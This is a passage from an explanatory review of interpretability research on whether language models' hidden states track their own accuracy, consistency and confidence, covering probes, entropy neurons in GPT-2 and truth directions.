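| Questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
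|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, output halfway | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, output halfway | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a single digit, after training on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. The medical test used subjects missing from the training, such as ophthalmology. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and science questions. Across all the test questions, the predictions were closer to consistency the further a question was from the training data (r = 0.49). The predictions also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

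This is roughly what the training should produce. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average accuracy over cases that the model can't tell apart. Suppose the model has only its probabilities for the options to go on, and these are calibrated, so that an option with probability p is right a fraction p of the time. Its expected accuracy, the average probability it puts on the right option, is then

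Σ p(i) × p(i) = Σ p(i)²

The sum of the squared probabilities is about 0.94 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. For an even spread over four options it is 0.25, the minimum, which matches the floor in Qwen's medical predictions. The sum rises as the probabilities become more concentrated. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so their numbers will differ. But a model that can't identify the right option can do little better than turn the spread of its probabilities into an expected score.

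Accuracy tracking requires something more, such as having learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

#### First-person and third-person metacognition

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model reads out how concentrated its own beliefs are. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, because the model learns how often it is right on particular topics, much as an outside observer could.

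Two features of the experiment support the first-person reading. First, the researchers prompted the model only for a prediction of accuracy, so the final state was not the one that would produce an option's letter. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply directly, and the trained model had to estimate how concentrated its answers would be in a different run. Second, the prediction still tracked consistency when the researchers put the output halfway through the network, so it probably didn't come simply from the probabilities at the end.

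But both versions of the experiment changed the models, which could no longer answer questions after training. Training may have turned the parts of the network that choose an option into parts that measure how concentrated the options' probabilities are. So the results show that a model can learn to report its consistency, but not whether the original models represented it internally.

A state can also track how consistent the model's answers are without being about the model. "The case for option B is much stronger than the case for the others" is a claim about ophthalmology, and a model that converted it into a percentage would behave the same way. The signal also fails the disagreement test on the medical questions, since the predictions there never fell below chance. "First-person" is a reasonable name for the model's access to information that an outside observer doesn't see directly,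 but it is misleading if it suggests that the state's content is about the model.

Accuracy tracking is, if anything, a stronger candidate for a representation of the model itself, since "this system often gets ophthalmology wrong" is about the system. But a representation of "ophthalmology questions are hard" would lead to much the same predictions.

The ten models could help to separate these possibilities. If a model's predictions match its own consistency more closely than another model's consistency on the same questions, general difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Yax and colleagues don't report this comparison. *FacLens* (2025), which used probes to predict errors before a model answered, gives a reason to make it. States from different models showed similar patterns before errors, and a probe could transfer from one model to another. Both results would be expected if the probes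 largely detect properties of the questions.

Yax and colleagues also cite a study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than the accuracy. Consistency there meant the chance of giving the same response again, which is closely related to the concentration of a model's probabilities but not quite the same.

### Errors that a model repeats

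A signal that tracks how consistent a model's answers are can't flag an answer that is consistently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors. They counted a model's wrong answer at temperature zero as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as it. As models grew from 1 to about 70 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

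The researchers tested four kinds of error detector on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe tested on familiar questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe tested on new questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy almost by definition fails to detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If every sampled answer has the same wrong meaning, the entropy is zero or close to it, and no right answer can look more certain. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would have the same problem, and a more accurate probe would reproduce it more closely.

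The probes in the table were small neural networks instead of weighted sums, and were trained on answers marked right or wrong. They did worse on self-consistent errors but still much better than chance. Concentration can't explain why they beat chance, because a detector that relied on it would rate these errors as the most reliable answers. The hidden states must contain something else that correlates with correctness, which might be as simple as the question's subject.

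Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may not be able to detect the errors it makes consistently. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a person with an answer key can detect some of these errors from the model's hidden states. Both could be true, because a model trained without an answer key for the relevant subject has no way to learn which of its consistent answers are false.

Reasoning before answering seems to make repeated errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree:

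Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n(a) is the number of those that give answer a. Seven of the ten answers about Yokozuna are wrong, with four giving 1972, two giving 1968 and one giving 1970. The chance that two wrong answers picked at random agree is (12 + 2 + 0)/42, or one in three.

This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five sets of questions. On 500 mathematics problems it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern held when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

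In the same 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for an answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off and wrong when reasoning was on.

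## Neurons that adjust the spread of the output

A probe can estimate how concentrated a model's answers will be, and some neurons in the model's last layer change that concentration. Gurnee and colleagues studied these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models, and named them after finding that increasing their activity changed the entropy of the output distribution more than increasing the activity of other neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they affect the output.

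These neurons change the model's confidence, mostly without changing which token it chooses. That makes them seem like promising candidates for a signal about the model itself, but a component can adjust confidence without measuring it.

### How an entropy neuron works

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes it through a fixed function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of output weights by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

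Before the unembedding, the model normalises the final state. In GPT-2, this step (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the state's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. Llama models use a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean or add offsets. Because of the division, lengthening the state without changing its direction doesn't affect the result.

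An entropy neuron writes in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so it has little direct effect on the logits. But it makes the state longer, so the normalisation divides the state by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

Suppose the state has length 5 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 8.66 perpendicular to the state, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(25 + 75) = 10, so the normalisation divides by twice as much and halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0.

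| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.867 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Second | 2 | 0.117 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Third | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.090 |

The entropy rises from about 0.44 to 0.83 nats (the unit for entropy in natural logarithms), and the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Doubling the temperature would have the same effect. The example ignores GPT-2's learned offsets, which don't shrink because the model adds them after the division.

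Such a neuron needs large weights because the squares of perpendicular lengths add, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a state of length 5 would only raise the state's length to about 5.1. If the state already extends in an ignored direction, a neuron can also narrow the distribution by cancelling part of that component.

### Finding the neurons

Training usually penalises large weights (weight decay), so a last-layer neuron with large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits is surprising. Stolfo and colleagues searched for such neurons.

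To measure the direct effect, they compared a neuron's output weights w with each token's row u(t) in the unembedding matrix:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of u(t) · w / (‖u(t)‖ ‖w‖)

LogitVar uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probabilities. A neuron with equal values for all tokens has a LogitVar of zero. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the researchers selected six neurons with a very low LogitVar and large weights.

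They then looked for the directions that the unembedding ignores. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the hidden state by how strongly a matrix responds to them. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the response drops almost to zero around number 755. The last dozen or so form what the researchers call an effective null space. The fraction of a neuron's length that lies in it is

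ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

where the columns of V₀ are the ignored directions. With 12 of them, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The six neurons write almost entirely into this space, so their ρ is close to 1.

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, may help to create this space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Pythia 160M, that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had more directions with little effect on the logits.

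### Testing the route through the normalisation

Weights alone don't show how a neuron affects the output, so the researchers also ran a causal intervention. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. The average size of this change is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that passes through the divisor is

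1 − direct effect / total effect

If an ablation changed the loss by 0.05 on average and by 0.01 with the divisor fixed, the share would be 0.8. This share is approximate because both effects are averages of absolute changes and the two routes can partly cancel.

For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were about the same, while for the six entropy neurons the total effect was much larger. The indirect share of the entropy neurons' effect was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Entropy neurons are therefore common, but in the Pythia and Gemma models most of their effect is direct.

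Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, independently tested whether entropy neurons work by changing the normalisation divisor. They gradually replaced every such divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant while training the models further, which should remove the neurons' effect if they work this way. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating each of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original model and had no effect in the altered one. The extra training explains part of this change, because the neurons also became weaker in a control model that kept its normalisation, but they lost their effect completely only in the model with constant divisors.

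The altered GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. (The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so it was probably 0.019.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for the entropy neurons alone to explain.

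### Why lower confidence can help

Spreading out the probabilities helps a model only when it is overconfident. In the example above, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is right and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third is right. If the right token is always either the first or the third, halving lowers the average loss when the third is right more than about 13% of the time, well above its original probability of 1.6%.

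Stolfo and colleagues found that neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. They call this hedging. They tested it by clipping the neuron, which means resetting its activation to its average whenever it rose above that average. In one web text, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

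A few confident mistakes can greatly raise a model's average loss. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation from GPT-2 XL, its average loss on one large collection of text was about 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median barely changed. They attribute the difference to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of passages.

### Token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons affect all tokens alike. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in the training text. Without information about the next token, a model can do no better than predict these frequencies. In Pythia 410M, the output distribution was closer to these frequencies when its entropy was higher.

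The relevant direction in the space of logits is the logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average of these logarithms. If three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the direction is about (0.83, 0.13, −0.96). Adding it to three equal logits makes the output probabilities equal to the token frequencies. Unlike shrinking the logits, moving along this direction can change which token is most likely.

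To find token frequency neurons, the researchers ablated neurons while holding the logits' position along this direction constant, and measured how much of the ablation's effect disappeared. For the strongest neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, about 60% of it did. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies much more than token frequency neurons did.

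When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M is active, the output moves closer to the token frequencies and the model becomes less confident. The neuron's weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers attribute this to the model predicting common tokens, on average, more often than their frequency warrants.

### Repeated text in GPT-2 Small

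The most detailed evidence about what activates an entropy neuron comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a sequence of 200. A model can predict each token in the second half by copying from the first. Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting the token that followed it.

GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half of the input, and the activations of four of its six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers clipped each neuron's activation to its average from the first half. Clipping neuron 11.2378 had the largest effect, lowering the already low entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model much less certain than it would otherwise have been. In 1,000 natural texts containing a repeated six-token phrase, clipping lowered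 the entropy by up to 20%.

Entropy neurons do not all change the model's confidence in the same direction. Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. Neuron 11.2870 lowered confidence, but mainly during the first few repeated tokens. Lower confidence is reasonable there because a repetition that has just begun may not continue. For example, if "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier in a text, the next "Mr." could introduce someone else.

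#### Which heads activate the neuron

To test whether induction heads cause the activity, the researchers forced them to attend to the first token of the text, which is what many heads do when they have nothing to copy. Doing this to one head, L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Doing it to L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference. Disabling all three heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first half, while disabling heads that don't copy had little effect.

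The next experiment tested how much of the induction heads' effect depended on which token they were copying. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the second half of the sequences, which should keep anything common to all repetitions and remove what was specific to the current token. With L5H1 replaced, the activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. By these rough figures, four fifths of the head's contribution doesn't depend on which token it is promoting. The researchers conclude that induction heads probably produce a general signal that copying is taking place.

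The signal seems to reach neuron 11.2378 indirectly. The heads' direct contribution to most of the entropy neurons was small and often had the wrong sign. The strongest direct contributions came from another attention head in the last layer and from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, which may convert the heads' signal into one that raises the neuron's activation.

### Copying false statements

If entropy neurons counteract overconfident copying, removing them might make a model copy more. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then ask the model to complete the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, answered "English". After the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons, it answered "Japanese".

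Such changes were rare. The researchers sorted the original answers into those that matched the model's own knowledge, copied the prompt, or did neither. After the ablation, only 0.4% of the answers based on the model's knowledge switched to copying, compared with 0.2% after ablating random neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had done neither, of which 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The corresponding figures were 6.2% for Llama-3-8B, 3.3% for GPT-2 and 2% for Pythia 1.4B. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of random sets did. In Mistral 7B and Pythia, the figure was only 91% to 93%, which could easily be chance.

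The ablation may understate the neurons' role because it replaced their activity with its average over these same prompts. All the prompts contain a repetition, so the average already includes whatever repetition normally adds to the neurons' activity.

It is also unclear why ablating these neurons changes the answer. The models always chose the most likely token, and shrinking or enlarging all the logits by the same factor cannot change which token that is. The changed answers must have another cause, such as the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens, or the learned offsets in models that have them. The experiment therefore supports a link between these neurons and copying, but not the idea that they prevent copying by lowering the model's confidence.

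### Larger models and chat training

Later work has extended the search to models with up to 8 billion parameters and suggests that large weights aren't essential. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found that neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ had smaller weights than other neurons, so they dropped weight size as a criterion.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why chat training changes a model's confidence. The researchers compared base and chat-trained versions of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. In each version, they identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selecting the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The lists for the two versions overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar weights and LogitVar, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons can't explain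 the difference in confidence.

That conclusion is too strong. The comparison covers the neurons' output weights but not their activations, which chat training could raise or lower by changing earlier layers. The selection could also have missed some entropy neurons if Llama-3.1-8B, like Llama-3-8B, has entropy neurons with small weights. A better test would swap the neurons' activations between the two versions and measure how much of the difference in confidence the swap transfers.

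### Regulating and monitoring

Entropy neurons clearly regulate the spread of the output distribution, and the question is whether any of them also monitor it, as a thermostat monitors the temperature of a room. A timer that turns the heating down at noon, because the room is usually warm by then, regulates the temperature without monitoring it.

On repeated text, neuron 11.2378 becomes more active as the model becomes more confident, and it lowers that confidence. This helps most when the model is confidently wrong. The model's copying heads trigger the neuron, so its activity could reasonably be read as a sign that the model is copying, which would be information about the model's processing and not about the text.

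The last point is weaker than it looks. The heads copy when the text repeats, so the signal could just as well indicate repetition. Disabling the heads stops the neuron from responding even though the text still repeats, but it would do the same to any repetition detector that depends on those heads.

#### What a last-layer neuron can measure

An entropy neuron acts before the model has computed its final distribution. All the neurons in the last MLP run in parallel, so no neuron's activation can depend on what the others add to the residual stream.

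This doesn't rule out monitoring, because a provisional distribution exists earlier. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that applying the unembedding to the state at any layer gives a distribution over tokens. A neuron in the last MLP reads a state that already contains most of this information. A single weighted sum can't compute an entropy, but earlier layers could have computed it and passed on the result.

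The size of the correction is harder for the neuron to compute. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) points out that attention and MLP layers read a normalised copy of the state, so they have no direct access to its length. An addition of 8.66 halves the logits if the state has length 5, but shrinks them by only about 1.5% if it has length 50. The same activation can therefore have different effects, unless training has kept the length predictable or other parts of the state indicate it.

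The ignored directions contain information about correctness. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues split the hidden state at the last token into the part the unembedding expresses strongly and the part it expresses weakly. A probe on the weak part alone predicted correctness well. But a probe on the whole state did barely better than one on the strong part, so the weak part mostly duplicates information in the strong part. The result doesn't show that any neuron measured the output, since a neuron that responds to familiar cues would also leave a signal that correlates with correctness.

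#### The evidence for a cue

The experiment with averaged head outputs is the best evidence that neuron 11.2378 works like the timer. The neuron stayed almost fully active when L5H1's output no longer favoured any particular token. A neuron that measured how strongly the model favoured its top token should have responded to this change.

Other heads could still have copied the right token, so the output may have stayed concentrated. Stolfo and colleagues don't report its entropy in this experiment. They also found that adding the averaged signal to the first half of the text, where nothing repeats, hardly activated the neuron, and they suggest that it also needs a signal from heads that detect duplicate tokens. But a neuron that monitored the model's confidence would also have stayed inactive there, because the model was not confident.

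Neuron 11.2870 is further evidence for the cue. It activates at the start of a repetition and then becomes less active, even though copying keeps the model confident. Attention head L5H1 first raises the neuron's activity and later lowers it. Neurons 11.2870 and 11.2378 both widen the distribution, but at different stages of a repetition, which suggests that they respond to different features of the text.

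The effect of token frequency neuron 23.417 also evidently varies in size and direction with the context. The neuron makes Pythia less confident on ordinary text, but clipping it on repeated text raised the entropy, so there it had been making the model more confident.

A component's effect on confidence doesn't by itself show what the component responds to. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, found that the head increases the entropy of the output, while most heads reduce it. The paper notes that such heads may have formed to suppress naive copying by earlier layers, in which case "calibration head" would be the wrong name for them.

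Training can produce a useful correction without the model monitoring itself. If GPT-2 was often overconfident when it copied, training would favour weights that lowered its confidence whenever it copied, and no state in the model would need to represent the overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues make a related distinction in their March study, describing entropy neurons as calibrating the output and not as computing a representation of confidence while the model answers.

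#### Separating the two

On repeated text, the cue and the concentration of the output occur together. An experimenter could separate them with two kinds of text.

Two texts could help show whether a neuron monitors the output distribution or responds to repetition. In the first, the model would be confident without any repetition, for example when it completes a well-known phrase. In the second, the same phrase would occur several times, followed by a different word each time, so the copying heads would be active but favour no single continuation. A neuron that monitors the distribution should be active on the first text and quiet on the second, while a neuron that responds to repetition should do the opposite. The example of "Mes" and "otherapy" can't distinguish the two, because the model may have predicted "otherapy" by copying it from earlier in the passage.

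Well-known phrases might introduce other cues, so the experimenter should also change the distribution directly. One could steer the state at a middle layer towards one token's row in the unembedding matrix, and repeat this for many tokens. This makes the provisional distribution more concentrated without changing the text. A monitor's activation should rise with the concentration, whichever token is most likely. Steering at a middle layer would still let the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 compute the spread and pass it on, if that is what they do.

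If a neuron passed the test, that would be much stronger evidence that it carries information about the model's own output distribution. It would still measure only how strongly the model favours its top token. An entropy neuron barely changes the order of the tokens, so it can make the model less sure of 1972 but can't favour 1966 over 1972, as the post-answer signal seems able to do.

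## Whether decodable correctness follows from ordinary content

A neuron can lower a model's confidence without measuring it. Similarly, a probe might predict a model's accuracy even though no state in the model represents accuracy. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Hidden states encode ordinary things, such as a question's topic and type, the fame of the person it names, and how strongly the model recalls a fact.
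2. These things go along with accuracy.
3. A probe trained on right and wrong answers will use any direction that separates them, whatever that direction represents.

If the premises are true, correctness would be decodable even in a model that didn't represent it.

A probe can predict correctness fairly well from a single crude feature. Suppose half the questions in a test are about famous people and half about obscure ones, and a model gets 80% of the famous half right and 30% of the obscure half. Famous people account for 8/11 of its right answers but only 2/9 of its wrong ones. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a probe that detects only fame would score the right answer higher in 8/11 × 7/9, or 57%, of pairs and tie them in another 37%. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is about 0.75. These numbers are invented, but the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.76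 on Mistral 7B's birth-year questions.

The argument shows that decodable correctness is weak evidence that a model represents its own correctness, but it doesn't show that the model has no such representation. Suppose someone puts the chance of such a representation at 20%, and thinks that a probe would succeed 99% of the time if it existed and 95% of the time if it didn't. A successful probe should then raise their estimate only slightly, to about 20.7%.

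The strength of a model's recall is a fact about the model, unlike the other items in the first premise, such as a person's fame, which are facts about the world. A probe that detects strong recall therefore finds information about the model itself. This doesn't show that the model represents that information, since carrying information isn't enough for representation.

### Errors that come from recall

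If probes detect recall rather than truth, they should do badly on errors that a model makes by recalling something. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences to complete with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and took its most likely completion.

They divided the answers into three groups. Correct answers count as factual recall. Associated errors are wrong answers that depend on something the model has learned about the person. For example, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago", which helps a model say where he studied but can also lead it to say he was born there. Unassociated errors are wrong answers that depend little on the person. For example, a model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston might say she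 was born in Portland.

To sort the errors, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how far the output distribution moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which one can write in terms of entropy:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here P and Q are the distributions before and after blocking, and M is their average. Suppose a model gives two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and blocking changes these to 0.5 and 0.5. Then M is 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is 0.611 − 0.163 − 0.347, or about 0.10. The divergence is zero if blocking leaves the distribution unchanged. An error counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

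| Group | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of Llama's mistakes were associated errors, but these were more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues measured fame by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. Among the least viewed people, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most viewed, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

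#### What happens inside the model

Inside the models, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. In both cases, the state at the name had about the same norm, and attention carried a lot of information from the name to the end of the sentence. In Llama's middle layers, the end-of-sentence states for different people then diverged sharply. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. It was about 0.5 for unassociated errors, probably because those states still mostly reflected the wording that the sentences shared. A probe could therefore detect most unassociated errors just by detecting that the state contains little information about the person.

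Some of this resemblance comes from the labelling. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to have a large effect on associated errors, because they defined those errors by that effect. They offer two other interventions as independent support, corrupting the states at the name and corrupting the state at the last token. The first isn't very independent, because the end of the sentence receives information about the name only through attention. Corrupting the name's states therefore tests nearly the same dependence as blocking attention to it.

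The threshold also sharpens the contrast. Every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, while many correct answers depend on it less than that average. Errors with moderate dependence count as unassociated.

#### How well probes detect each kind of error

The researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors of that kind and 1,000 correct answers, and tested it on 200 new examples of each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

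| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Fame of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues report scores of 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 for the others. The lowest scores come from the answer's probability and the person's fame, neither of which needs a probe. Detectors that use the model's internal activity scored 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors. The best of them has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, which is clearly better than guessing. In Mistral, the best score was 0.63.

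These results support the second and third premises. Fame alone detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, and when fame no longer separates right from wrong, the probes lose most of their advantage over guessing. But the remaining 0.69 shows that the state contains something else correlated with correctness. It could be a trace of the right answer, or simply which of the four facts is needed to complete the sentence. Some of it may also be the spread of the model's answers, since agreement among five sampled answers detected associated errors with an AUROC of 0.62.

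#### Training a model to refuse

The researchers then trained Llama to decline to answer. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers it was meant to keep. This version refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. They trained another version the same way on associated errors, and it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated errors.

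The version that reached 82% also refused 29.5% of the prompts that the original model had completed correctly, about the same as the 28% it refused among prompts that had led to associated errors. One would expect these similar rates if it had learned to refuse when recall was weak.

The study covers only two fairly small models, four facts about people, and states from before the answer. A model that has already written "Chicago" might still detect the mistake when it processes that answer, as Gemma sometimes does in the experiments on post-answer tokens.

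### Directions for truth

The idea that hidden states contain a signal for truth is older than most of the work on confidence. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, that a classifier could tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Collin Burns and colleagues had already found a way to do this without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later reported that a single direction for truth worked across several kinds of fact.

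Azaria and Mitchell's classifier separated true statements from false ones. The paper's title suggests a state about the model, since to lie is to say what one doesn't believe, but a statement such as "Yokozuna was born in 1966" is about a wrestler. The direction that separates true from false statements probably depends on what the model learned in training, but it doesn't follow that the direction means "this model accepts this". Accepting a claim is different from representing that one accepts it. A child who thinks that whales are fish has a belief about whales, but she may never have thought about her own beliefs.

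#### How far the directions transfer

A state that meant "this answer is right" should work for any kind of question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they recorded the hidden state after the right answer and after each wrong one, and calculated

d = h(question, right answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer)

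They averaged d over the 50 questions to get a direction, and then chose the option whose state extended furthest along it.

They also tried a simpler direction, from the state with no answer to the state with the right answer. It was much more consistent from question to question, but on school science questions it led Gemma 2 2B to the right option only 27.6% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. Choosing the option with the highest log-probability gave 44.4%, and using the contrast between right and wrong answers gave 66.5%. The simpler direction had mostly captured the presence of an answer.

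The next table shows the results of applying the direction from the science questions to other collections. Each number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option with the highest log-probability.

| Test questions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
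| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending for a text | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |

The direction mostly transferred between school subjects, but it made the models worse at choosing an ending. On the questions that invite common falsehoods, a direction from 50 questions of the same kind did far better, with gains of 38 to 45 points. Armstrong and colleagues think this second direction separates cautious answers from overconfident ones. If so, a direction that responded only to an assertive tone could do well on these questions.

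This pattern fits the argument from ordinary content, since each collection has its own features that go along with right answers. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly perpendicular directions. The angles are weaker evidence than the transfer results, because in Qwen 2.5 1.5B the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points even though its cosine similarity with the biology direction was below 0.16.

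A probe's success on a new task can also show what its direction responds to. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, using the token after each option of easy science questions, to detect which option the model would choose as correct. They applied the probes to questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" In the middle and late layers of both models, the probes picked the right colour every time. A model needs no stored facts to answer these questions, so the direction probably represents whether an option fits the question.

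Wong and colleagues treat the right option and the option the model chooses as the same thing. The questions are so easy that the model usually chooses the right option, so the results don't show which of the two the probe detects.

### Two routes to a verdict

A probe applied to a finished answer could rely on how the answer relates to the question, or on the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues claim in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) that hidden states contain both kinds of evidence. They trained probes to detect wrong answers from hidden states at the answer, testing 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question datasets.

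For each question, they identified the tokens that mattered most. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?" these are "capital" and "South Carolina". They then blocked all later tokens from attending to those tokens and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the case question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it didn't.

Removing the question and giving the model only its answer changed the probe's score a lot in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Replacing the subject of a question with one from another question, which made a right answer wrong, changed the probe's prediction much more often in question-anchored cases. These cases also involved more famous subjects, and the models had answered more of them correctly.

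As in Cheang's study, the intervention defines the groups, so part of the difference between them is guaranteed. Some evidence comes from before the sorting, when the researchers estimated how strongly each verdict depended on attention from the answer to the question. The estimates formed two clusters, one near zero.

The link with accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Blocking the question may usually make the probe classify an answer as wrong, because the state no longer shows that the answer fits anything. The classification would then change mainly for answers that the probe first classified as right. These answers would make up most of the question-anchored group, so that group would be more accurate whether or not the model had two ways of encoding truth. Comparing the two groups only among answers that received the same classification before blocking could rule this out.

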